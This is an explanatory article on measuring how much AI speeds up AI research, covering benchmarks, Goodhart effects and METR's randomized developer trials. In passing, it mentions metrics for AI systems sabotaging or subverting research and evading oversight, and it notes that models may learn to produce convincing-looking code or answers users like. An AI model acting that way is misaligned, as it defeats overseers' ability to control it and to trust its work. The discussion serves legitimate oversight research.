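# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, with measures that are hard to optimize

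## What is being measured, and why benchmark scores are not enough

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems, from choosing ideas and writing code to running experiments and interpreting the results. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use their own models for a large part of this work. AI systems wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If better models speed up research, and faster research yields better models, progress could become self-reinforcing, and society would have less time to prepare for what the new systems can do. Governments and independent researchers therefore want early measurements of how much AI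 is already speeding up AI research.

The quickest measures to get are scores on public benchmarks, which are published sets of automatically scored tasks that anyone can use to test a model. Developers can also train their models on these tasks, and they have commercial reasons to score well. Researchers have therefore turned to other measures, including experiments on people at work, staff surveys and company records. Most of these take longer than running a benchmark, and some may be no harder to inflate.

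### What it means for AI to do research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe AI research as a cycle of four activities. Researchers think up ideas and decide which to try. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They run the experiments, sometimes by just starting a program and sometimes by spreading a job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI has progressed furthest on the code. Chan and colleagues found little data on monitoring and repairing large training runs. On choosing ideas, they cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

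This cycle can be automated to different degrees. A researcher may ask a model for hypotheses and do the rest by hand, or give a whole project to a team of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a task with little supervision. As automation increases, the researcher's job changes, since someone who no longer writes code may spend much of the day checking it.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The *extent of automation* is the share of AI research work that AI systems do, whether or not progress gets faster. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI tools raise what one researcher produces in a given time. *Overall research speedup* is the factor by which AI tools raise the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

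An imaginary laboratory has ten researchers. Each needs ten working days to prepare an experiment, five for the code and five for choosing the idea and studying earlier results, so together they prepare ten experiments every two weeks. The laboratory's computers could run twelve in that time. Now AI agents take over the coding and do it in almost no time. The extent of automation is 50%, measured by the hours the work used to take. Each researcher now prepares an experiment in five days, an uplift of 2. The laboratory therefore prepares twenty experiments every two weeks, but its computers can still run only twelve, so the overall speedup is 1.2, or somewhat more if the researchers pick the twelve most promising. If each researcher instead has to spend four days checking the agents' code, uplift falls to about 1.1, but the extent of automation stays at 50% because AI still writes all the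 code.

Real figures diverge in much the same way. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to the shared code base) eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI systems, calculated that under standard economic assumptions this would imply a researcher uplift of about 2.8. He calls this uplift serial, meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.8 times faster at everything. Hiring 2.8 times as many researchers would probably achieve less, because people duplicate each other's work. After allowing for the part that computing power plays in research, he got an overall speedup of about 1.8. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of human code, which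 Kwa himself doubts, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Still, in every model he tried, the overall speedup was far from eightfold.

Computing power is only one constraint on research progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues add diminishing returns (the easy discoveries are made first), tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. People may also keep doing research that AI could do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call R&D automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. Companies might still employ humans for it, they note, because new tools spread slowly or because regulation hinders automation. Any of these factors can therefore limit how much a capable model speeds up progress.

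Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a laboratory in which AI does nearly everything, but progress is no faster because all the other work is delayed by one human activity, such as setting the direction of research. If AI then took over that activity, progress could accelerate suddenly and dramatically, although the extent of automation would rise by only a few points.

### What benchmarks and time horizons can show

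SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. The model receives the code and one of these reports or requests, then writes a change, and automated tests check whether it works. Other benchmarks come closer to research. MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can replicate published papers from scratch. All of them are cheap compared with studying people at work, and a developer can publish a score on the day it releases a model.

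METR devised the *time horizon* because the percentage of tasks solved is hard to translate into amounts of work. METR times skilled people on tasks of very different lengths, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model's horizon is shorter at higher success rates, since models fail more often on long tasks. When the GovAI paper appeared in March 2026, the best model had a horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes at 80% success. A ten-hour horizon at 50% success doesn't mean that a model can take over ten hours of a researcher's week, because the figure refers to tasks like those in the test, and the model fails half of them at that length.

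Benchmark tasks need a definite goal and a checkable answer so that a program can score them, whereas researchers work with vague objectives, over long periods, on projects that depend on other projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Most benchmarks also test software engineering but not the choice of ideas, and they test the model alone, although in practice people and models work together. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues put it, rising scores are evidence that automation is getting closer, but they might not show how far away it is. For example, in METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

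In January 2026 a research team reported that a simple AI model had beaten the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. Yet METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change of slope in the public records for nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, two standard exercises in training small models more efficiently. AI had contributed to some of those records, and METR had expected an acceleration and could not fully explain its absence. The finding shows that success on chosen problems can be weak evidence of how fast a field is moving, though progress inside companies may differ from the public records.

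Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores become so high that they no longer distinguish between models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and notes that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the coding benchmark, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, saturated all of the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. Even the tasks behind METR's time horizon can saturate, although METR designed them not to, according to GovAI's short summary of its paper. Saturation makes benchmarks less useful for warning, because they stop distinguishing between models just as the models become most interesting.

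Another problem is contamination, the leaking of test items into training data. This can happen without anyone cheating, because many benchmarks draw their tasks from the same public code, competitions and papers that developers use to train their models. A model that has seen the solution can reproduce it, and its score then overstates what it could do with a new problem.

### How people optimize a measure

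Economists and social scientists met this difficulty long before AI developers did. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reviewed a new approach to monetary policy that the British authorities had adopted in 1971, with troublesome results. His law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that a regularity found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such a regularity may be real and yet depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Benchmark scores may likewise have tracked usefulness well enough while few people were aiming at them.

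Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated a related law in the 1970s. The more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that it should be monitoring. In one of his cases, contractors whose pay depended on gains in pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers to particular items on the final test.

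A developer that trains on the benchmark is the AI counterpart of those contractors. It can crudely copy the answers, or it can build thousands of practice tasks that resemble the test. The practice tasks do make the model better at tasks of that type, though perhaps at little else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities from broad ones in their economic models to allow for the possibility that AI systems improve at optimizing AI R&D benchmarks without improving at the wider range of economically valuable tasks. Campbell noted that people were still arguing over whether tutoring on similar items was acceptable, and the line between practice and cheating is no easier to draw with AI.

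A developer can raise its benchmark score without training on the test by choosing among models. Suppose a company has ten variants of equal quality and each score has a random error of about two points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about three points above the true value, and the company will be tempted to publish that one. In 2025 critics accused Meta of optimizing special variants of its Llama 4 model for leaderboard rankings, and of possibly training on test data; Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed this.

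A company can report selectively on any measure, even one that nobody can train on, by publishing its good results and leaving out the weak ones. A company that fears government intervention also has reason to understate how much of its research AI does. A measure that is hard to exaggerate may therefore still be easy to understate, which is worse for a warning signal.

Lastly, people change how they work to suit the measure. Soviet factories with targets set by weight made the heaviest nails they could. Lines of code can be inflated in a similar way, even when nobody intends to deceive. Kwa mentions AI code that takes more lines to do the same thing, and small conveniences that nobody would have written by hand. Both would become more common if managers began to reward the number of lines.

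### Score corruption and target effect

The discussion so far has combined two problems that need different remedies. *Score corruption* occurs when a measure rises without a matching rise in what it is meant to measure. *Target effect* occurs when developers shift their work towards what a measure rewards, even if the measure stays accurate. Suppose a measure were perfect, rising only when AI research gets faster. Nobody could corrupt it, since the only way to raise the score would be to speed up research. But a company could still pursue a high score, for prestige or to impress investors. If the measure is meant to warn of an acceleration, pursuing a high score helps cause that acceleration.

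Leaked answers corrupt scores on a public coding benchmark, and developers also put more effort into coding because they know it will be tested. Keeping the tasks secret removes most of the first problem but not the second, as long as developers know that the hidden test concerns coding. The resulting score may accurately measure skill at repairing software. If it is used to measure research speed, however, the gain is a corruption of the score unless the new skill also gets research done faster.

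In a field trial, engineers do their ordinary work while researchers randomly allow or forbid AI for each task and compare the completion times. The tasks have no answer key to memorize and did not exist when the developer trained the model. Whoever runs the trial could still distort the result by recruiting enthusiasts or picking tasks that suit the tools, and participants could finish sooner by doing worse work. But a better result mostly requires tools that save people time, so the trial is hard to corrupt. The target effect remains, because a company that wanted a high uplift figure would try to build better tools for its researchers.

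This is probably less of a worry for trials than for benchmarks. The lead over competitors that Chan, Winter and colleagues expect automation to bring already gives AI companies a far stronger motive to speed up their research than a published figure could. A trial is also harder to optimize for. Developers can run an automatic benchmark every day and adjust a model to it, whereas a trial needs people, takes much longer and yields a single noisy number. But a warning also needs to come quickly, and results that reach outsiders quickly can reach developers just as quickly.

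### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* has the fullest list of alternatives, proposing fourteen metrics grouped by how the data is collected. Five are experimental: AI performance on research tasks, how that compares with humans and human–AI teams on the same tasks, tests of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Two rely on surveys, one about how staff use AI and how much more productive they think it makes them, the other about AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three are operational, recorded as work happens: how researchers divide their time, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. Four are organizational: the number of researchers and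 the spread of their performance, what a company uses its computing power for, computing's share of research spending, and the list of actions AI systems may take without human approval.

These groups do not correspond to the three quantities. Several of the metrics relate to the extent of automation, and the staff survey measures something close to researcher uplift. Only the fall in required computing power tracks AI progress directly, and it does not show how much of that progress is due to AI. Four of the fourteen metrics concern only oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly. They concede that companies would collect most of the data themselves, which makes the figures hard to verify, and that many of the metrics would show a worrying trend only after the automation behind it had taken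 place.

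## METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which it paid sixteen developers to do their ordinary work, with a simulated coin flip deciding whether they could use AI on each task. Because the assignment was random, any difference in working time larger than chance would explain must come from access to the tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although the developers thought it had saved them time.

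METR told the developers it recruited that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research. The trial covered writing and debugging code, but not choosing ideas or running large experiments. A few of the projects were machine-learning libraries, such as scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, but others, including a compiler for Haskell, had little to do with AI.

### How the trial worked

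METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, about twenty qualified, and several of those left early. METR also discarded the work of three participants, two because their projects had stopped development and one because of widespread cheating. The sixteen developers in the final data had on average worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 changes to them. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

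Each developer first listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They then estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR randomized the tasks only after these steps. The order matters because AI can change how people divide up their work, and someone who splits one job into three will finish more tasks without getting more done. Fixing the list in advance largely avoided this problem.

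The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. The models were mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the subscriptions and briefly trained each developer in a live call. On the other tasks, developers could not use any generative AI, including AI code completion, but could use ordinary search engines.

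Developers submitted each finished task to the project for review, usually by another contributor, and then made any changes the reviewer wanted. They reported their own working time separately for before and after review, leaving out the days spent waiting for a reviewer. They also recorded their screens for most of the work.

Self-reported times can be inaccurate, so Becker and colleagues compared them with the length of the recordings. On the tasks where they had both, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own reports and 25% by the recordings. Roughly 12% of tasks had not been reviewed when the study ended. For these, the researchers filled in the average time developers spent after review on other tasks in the same group. They also tried extreme assumptions, adding an hour to each unreviewed task in one group and nothing to those in the other. The slowdown was then 14% or 23%, depending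 on which group got the extra hour.

### From working times to an estimate

In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But chance had put slightly harder tasks into that group. Before the coin flip, developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

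T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. α is a constant, δ captures how closely the actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the remaining variation. Because the equation uses logarithms, β describes a proportional change, so a 10% increase counts the same for a short task as for a long one. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip could not affect them. Including the forecasts removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty without biasing the result.

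The percentage change in working time is e^β − 1, so the estimate of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%, so the data only just exclude no effect. Other versions of the regression gave similar estimates, although calculating the uncertainty by resampling developers as well as tasks produced a somewhat wider interval. Taking 19% more time corresponds to a researcher uplift factor of about 0.84 on these tasks.

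This finding is about the tools of early 2025. METR's later data suggest a speedup instead, though they have their own problems.

### The gap between belief and measurement

Becker and colleagues had collected forecasts from the developers and from two groups of outside experts, and they asked the developers again after the trial. The last column of the table shows 1 divided by the working time, where the time without AI is set to 1.

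| Source of the figure | Change in working time with AI | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The experts had detailed information about the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and could earn $50 or in some cases $100 for an accurate answer, but their answers were less accurate than the developers'. It is more surprising that the developers learned so little from taking part. After working on their own tasks both with and without AI, they lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%.

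The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, since the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6 both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help. The researchers found no slowdown on tasks where developers expected it to save at least a third of the time. But the developers were wrong about AI's overall effect, expecting it to speed them up when it actually slowed them down.

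The two sets of developer estimates are not perfectly comparable, because developers made a forecast for each task, whereas the exit survey asked for a single number for all their tasks (2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for twice as slow). The wording could perhaps account for a few percentage points, but hardly for the gap between 20% less time and 19% more.

METR (2025) considered the gap between belief and measurement a firmer result than the slowdown. Even if the true slowdown lay near the bottom of the interval, where AI made almost no difference to working time, the developers would still have been far too optimistic. METR also thought the gap was more likely to hold in other settings. For these reasons it considered labelling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but it decided to state the slowdown openly because it was a real measurement and was hard to reconcile with METR's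 own research on how quickly models were learning to do longer tasks. Playing it down would have misled readers if METR generally overestimated AI.

The gap means that a company's staff could sincerely report a large research speedup that does not exist. We can't tell from one trial how often this happens, and the error might be smaller where tools help more. But the developers in this trial made the error despite their expertise and recent experience.

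### What may have caused the slowdown

Becker and colleagues had viewers label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After they removed faulty recordings and those that didn't match the reported times, 74 tasks remained. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. The share of time with no visible activity on the screen also rose somewhat. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI tasks, and waiting for it took about 4%.

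The researchers then went through 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between subsets of the tasks. They judged five likely to have contributed:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI. Since they could always choose not to use it, a person with accurate expectations should not have lost much time.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers had rated as familiar.
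- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such surroundings, for example by making unwanted edits elsewhere in the code.
- AI output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said that they often had to make major changes to AI code.
- Much of what one needs to know about an old project is in nobody's documentation. One developer gave the example of a line that must stay for the sake of backwards compatibility, which the model had no way of knowing.

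Another ten explanations remained unresolved. Developers may have chosen AI because it was less tiring, even when it was slower; 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may also have done more than the task required because AI made extras easy to add. They wrote more code on the AI tasks, though the difference could be due to chance. But developers who said their tasks had grown in this way slowed down less than the rest, when they should have slowed down more if the extra work were the cause. Some also said taking part in an experiment led them to use AI more than was sensible.

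The evidence went against the remaining six possible explanations for the slowdown. One was that developers were working in an unfamiliar editor, but those who used nearly the same editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with it. Another was that developers broke the rules on AI use, but viewers found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. They found no AI use in about 16% of recordings where it was allowed. The models developers used were also not outdated at the time.

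The trial randomized AI use across tasks but not familiarity or project size, and the subsets are small, so these results don't settle the causes. Becker and colleagues call this part of their evidence speculative, and their list is best read as hypotheses for larger trials to test.

### What participants said

The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports the view of Quentin Anthony, one of the four participants whom AI appeared to speed up. He finished his tasks in 38% less time when using it. Anthony attributed the general slowdown more to habits than to lack of skill. He argued that developers keep trying long after they should have given up because the model often seems close to a solution. He also found models good at writing tests but poor at low-level work such as programming graphics chips, and less reliable as a conversation grew longer.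 He recommended starting new conversations often and limiting the time spent with a model.

Several comments in the paper are consistent with this. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work himself. Another went on Twitter while he waited for the AI. Developers also had good experiences, mostly with unfamiliar things. One who had never used Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved him three hours.

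Another participant, who maintains a project of about a million lines of code, later wrote that AI agents kept missing its conventions even with many examples nearby, and that he had to check their work continually. He thought getting an agent to do repetitive jobs was more fun than doing them by hand, but probably no faster. If others felt the same, enjoyment may partly explain why they overestimated their speed.

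Individual results, including Anthony's, are not very reliable, because each person did only about fifteen tasks and a few that go badly can largely determine the result. One participant got his own figure from METR, with an interval from 200% slower to 40% faster. He also said he had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. That would bias the estimate against AI if AI helped most on those tasks.

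### Criticisms and replies

METR studied only 16 developers and did not choose them at random. The small sample matters less because every developer worked under both conditions, so a slow developer adds time to both groups, and the trial compared 246 tasks. But more tasks per person do not make the developers more typical. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they do not claim to represent most software developers, and that their result is not evidence that AI fails to speed up most of them.

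The objection that drew the most detailed reply was that participants had too little practice. Willison (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post named after the paper, pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor before the trial. He suspected that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that most participants were still at the start of it. He noted in support that one of the developers who gained most from AI was also among the most experienced with Cursor.

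Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered that developers in some earlier studies had no more experience with their tools and still worked faster. More than 90% of the participants had reasonable experience prompting models, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill before anyone knew the result. Rush also saw a problem with testing people who have relied on AI for years. They may have become worse at programming without it, in which case a trial would show a larger speedup even if AI helped them no more than before. He granted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and that the study provided little evidence about those.

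The data give Willison's theory little support, though they do not refute it. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made no real difference to the slowdown, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. At first, only one developer was known to have more than 50 hours, and he seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI. Adding his tasks brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero, but two developers are too few to show the effect of long practice.

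There is little disagreement about the choice of projects. Willison agreed with Rush that no single factor was likely to explain everything, but the one that struck him most was the developers' deep knowledge of their own code. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know. This limits what one can infer about AI companies, where some people maintain large old systems and others write short programs to try out an idea. The average effect at such a company would depend on how much of each kind of work its staff do.

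The projects also had unusually strict quality standards. They expect documentation, thorough tests and a consistent style, and 75% of participants said they read every line of AI code. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by itself, but left out documentation or tests or broke the style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works might count that as success, but in the trial the developer had to finish the work, and the time this took was included in the measurement. The benchmark's standard may be closer to what people need for throwaway research code, in which case the trial would understate how much AI helps with it.

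Some readers objected to the pay of $150 an hour because hourly pay rewards slow work. But that incentive applied both with and without AI, so it would explain the result only if developers deliberately slowed down more when they had AI. Becker and colleagues had considered bonuses for finished tasks but feared that developers would split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. They expected hourly pay to have little effect.

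### Why a model developer could hardly train on it

Becker and colleagues contrast their trial with an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers had to write a basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests. Developers with an AI assistant were 56% faster. Models' training data probably contains many similar servers.

METR's trial offers much less to train on. A model may well have been trained on the public code of these projects, but the tasks were work that developers wanted to do next, so most would have had no finished solution to copy. The tasks also had no automatic score. The trial took roughly 500 hours of skilled work to produce one estimate, whereas training a model requires feedback on a vast number of attempts.

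Timing people as they work also keeps a model from scoring well just by seeming useful. A model can learn to write code that looks convincing, or to give answers that users like, and this might well raise their opinion of how much time it saves. But if they have to repair the code before a reviewer will accept it, the repair adds to the measured time. The developers mistakenly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, so a measure based on their impressions would have missed this extra work.

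Participants could still distort the result, because they knew when they were using AI and reported their own times. METR's recruits had little to gain from either answer, and most of their work was recorded on video. A company's employees might be less neutral if they knew which figure management hoped for.

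## The repeat trial and why it gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the 19% slowdown it had measured earlier that year. The design was nearly the same, and each task was again randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. METR (2026) published results in February 2026 from more than 800 tasks by 57 developers in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its change history). But METR considered the data an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

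Ten of the 57 had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

### What the trial found

METR reports the change in working time when developers could use AI, so a negative number means tasks took less time. The table's last column converts this into speed, where 1 is the speed without AI.

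| Group | Change in working time | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Repeat trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Repeat trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the repeat trial include zero, so neither rules out that AI made no difference. The evidence for a change since the first trial is somewhat stronger. If the top two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in forty. But the estimates come from overlapping groups of people, and the ten who returned were those still willing to do half their tasks without AI.

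The small effect among the new developers is surprising, because the first trial suggested that AI helps least in large, old projects that the developer knows well, and this group had more small and new projects. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, since their intervals overlap so much, or the groups may have differed in which people and tasks stayed out.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", though it also calls the method unreliable. The two statements are compatible if the missing data would have shown larger gains than the data METR obtained,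 as METR believes.

### The missing developers and tasks

During 2025, many open-source developers took up coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. More of them told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help with the research and liking AI too much to give it up. The trial therefore lacked the developers who expected the most from AI.

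Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. At least one participant in the first trial had also done this, but by the second trial METR considered the problem serious enough to undermine the result.

Holding back tasks shrinks the measured effect, as an invented example shows. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take four hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 3.6 hours each, a saving of only 10%, and the other four take one hour each. The whole list would take 40 hours without AI and takes 25.6 hours with it, a saving of 36%. But the developer is willing to do only the first six tasks without AI, so they submit only those to the trial and do the other four with AI outside it. The trial therefore measures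 a saving of 10%, even though the randomization worked perfectly on the tasks submitted.

Suppose a better model cuts the time for each of the four suitable tasks from an hour to fifteen minutes. The true saving rises to 43.5%, but the trial still measures 10%. If the developer also holds back more tasks because the model is better, the measured saving could fall. This is a serious defect in a warning signal, and it arises even when nobody tries to manipulate the result.

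It is hard to say how large the bias was in the real trial. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who held back at least some tasks, and METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. The direction of the bias also depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, they greatly overestimated AI's overall effect but had some idea of which tasks it suited, so METR is reasonable to think the estimates are probably too low.

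The lower pay probably made selection worse. Someone who expects AI to save many hours gives up more by working without it, and $50 an hour makes up for less of that loss than $150 does. METR considers developers' rising expectations the main cause. But the pay, the tools and the mix of projects all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference between the trials.

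### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This partly undoes the randomization, because if developers abandon the longest tasks in that group, the remaining ones are easier. Work without AI would then look faster than it was, and AI would look less helpful. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

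Agents also made working time hard to record. Suppose a developer gives an agent a job, works on something else for 40 minutes, and then spends 20 minutes checking the agent's code. The job took an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Recording the full hour makes AI look slow, while recording 20 minutes leaves out any time lost switching between jobs. Some participants told METR that this made it difficult to report their time.

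A trial in which participants work on one task at a time may also miss some of what agents can do. In an exploratory study of transcripts from its own staff, METR (2026) found larger estimated time savings among people who ran more agents at once. It recommends that future trials let participants work on several tasks at once, or give them larger tasks to divide among agents. Time per task would then be a poor measure, and researchers might have to compare what people finish in a day or a week. That would bring back the problem of people splitting their work into smaller pieces, which the original design largely avoided.

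Developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The recorded times would understate AI's benefit if it led developers to write more tests, and overstate it if they accepted worse code when using AI.

### Time saved and value gained

Even with full cooperation, the result would depend on which tasks people chose. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of their work.

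METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two and now writes four documents and eight code changes. The old list of tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, a factor of 8/6, or 1.33. The new list takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a factor of 1.5. The increase in value lies between these two factors. METR assumes for illustration that value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, so it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

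The range widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a code change took five hours and AI cut this to one, the same method would give 1.67 for the old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new tasks. In extreme cases, people do tasks only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". For example, someone might have an agent build an elaborate display of research data that would have taken a week by hand. The time saved is real, but it is a poor measure of how much faster the research is going.

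METR (2026), reporting on a later survey, says that the tasks in its two trials plausibly lie somewhere between the old mix and the new one. Participants chose the tasks knowing that they might or might not get AI. Holding back the tasks best suited to AI would have moved the measured saving towards the lower figure, while submitting tasks they would never have considered before AI would have moved it towards the higher one. The ordering also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that the order could reverse in practice, and the developers' mistaken beliefs in the first trial are some reason to take that seriously.

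### A reanalysis of the published data

METR published its data, and the blogger TFD (2026) used them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to examine how much the effect varied. Across all developers, TFD found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest.

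This fits METR's explanation, since it suggests that AI helped more on the tasks developers most wanted to do with it. The evidence is weak, though. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty of the estimates. A 12% cut is also much smaller than one would expect if AI were saving an hour or more on most of these tasks.

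To compare developers, TFD used a statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each person but pulls each estimate towards the group average, so that a few lucky tasks don't count too much. The largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%.

TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the trial. Averaging these assumed gains with the observed results gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose values that lean towards a high estimate, and warns that the method cannot truly correct for selection because nobody observed the missing tasks.

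The missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 would save 90%, far more than TFD's highest estimate. If such tasks made up a fifth of someone's work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and AI saved 6% on the rest, the overall saving would be about 23%. If they made up two-fifths, it would be about 40%. The trial data are not enough to determine the actual share, or whether the developer who expected to save 18 hours would have done so.

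### Six other ways to measure productivity

METR listed six lines of research it might pursue instead, three of which keep randomization. In shorter, more intensive experiments, participants would go without AI for less time, so fewer of them might refuse or withhold tasks, especially if the pay were higher. Researchers could also watch more closely how people divide their attention among agents. But each participant would complete fewer tasks, and projects that take weeks would not fit.

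If researchers gave everyone fixed tasks, participants could not choose which ones to submit. Several people could do the same task, some with AI and some without, and researchers could hold them all to the same standard of quality. But people who dislike working without AI could still decline to take part, and participants would seldom know the code as well as they know their own projects. The researchers' choice of tasks could also favour or disadvantage AI. Developers could train their models on any task that became public, as they can with a benchmark, so this design would be easier to optimize for than the original trial.

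METR could also randomize by developer, so that each person used AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would no longer have to consider, for each task, whether they might lose access to AI. But some people would have to work without AI for the whole trial, and METR expects that even more would refuse to join. The results would also be less precise, because the repeat trial would have had 57 random assignments instead of more than 800, and differences in speed between people would have added more noise.

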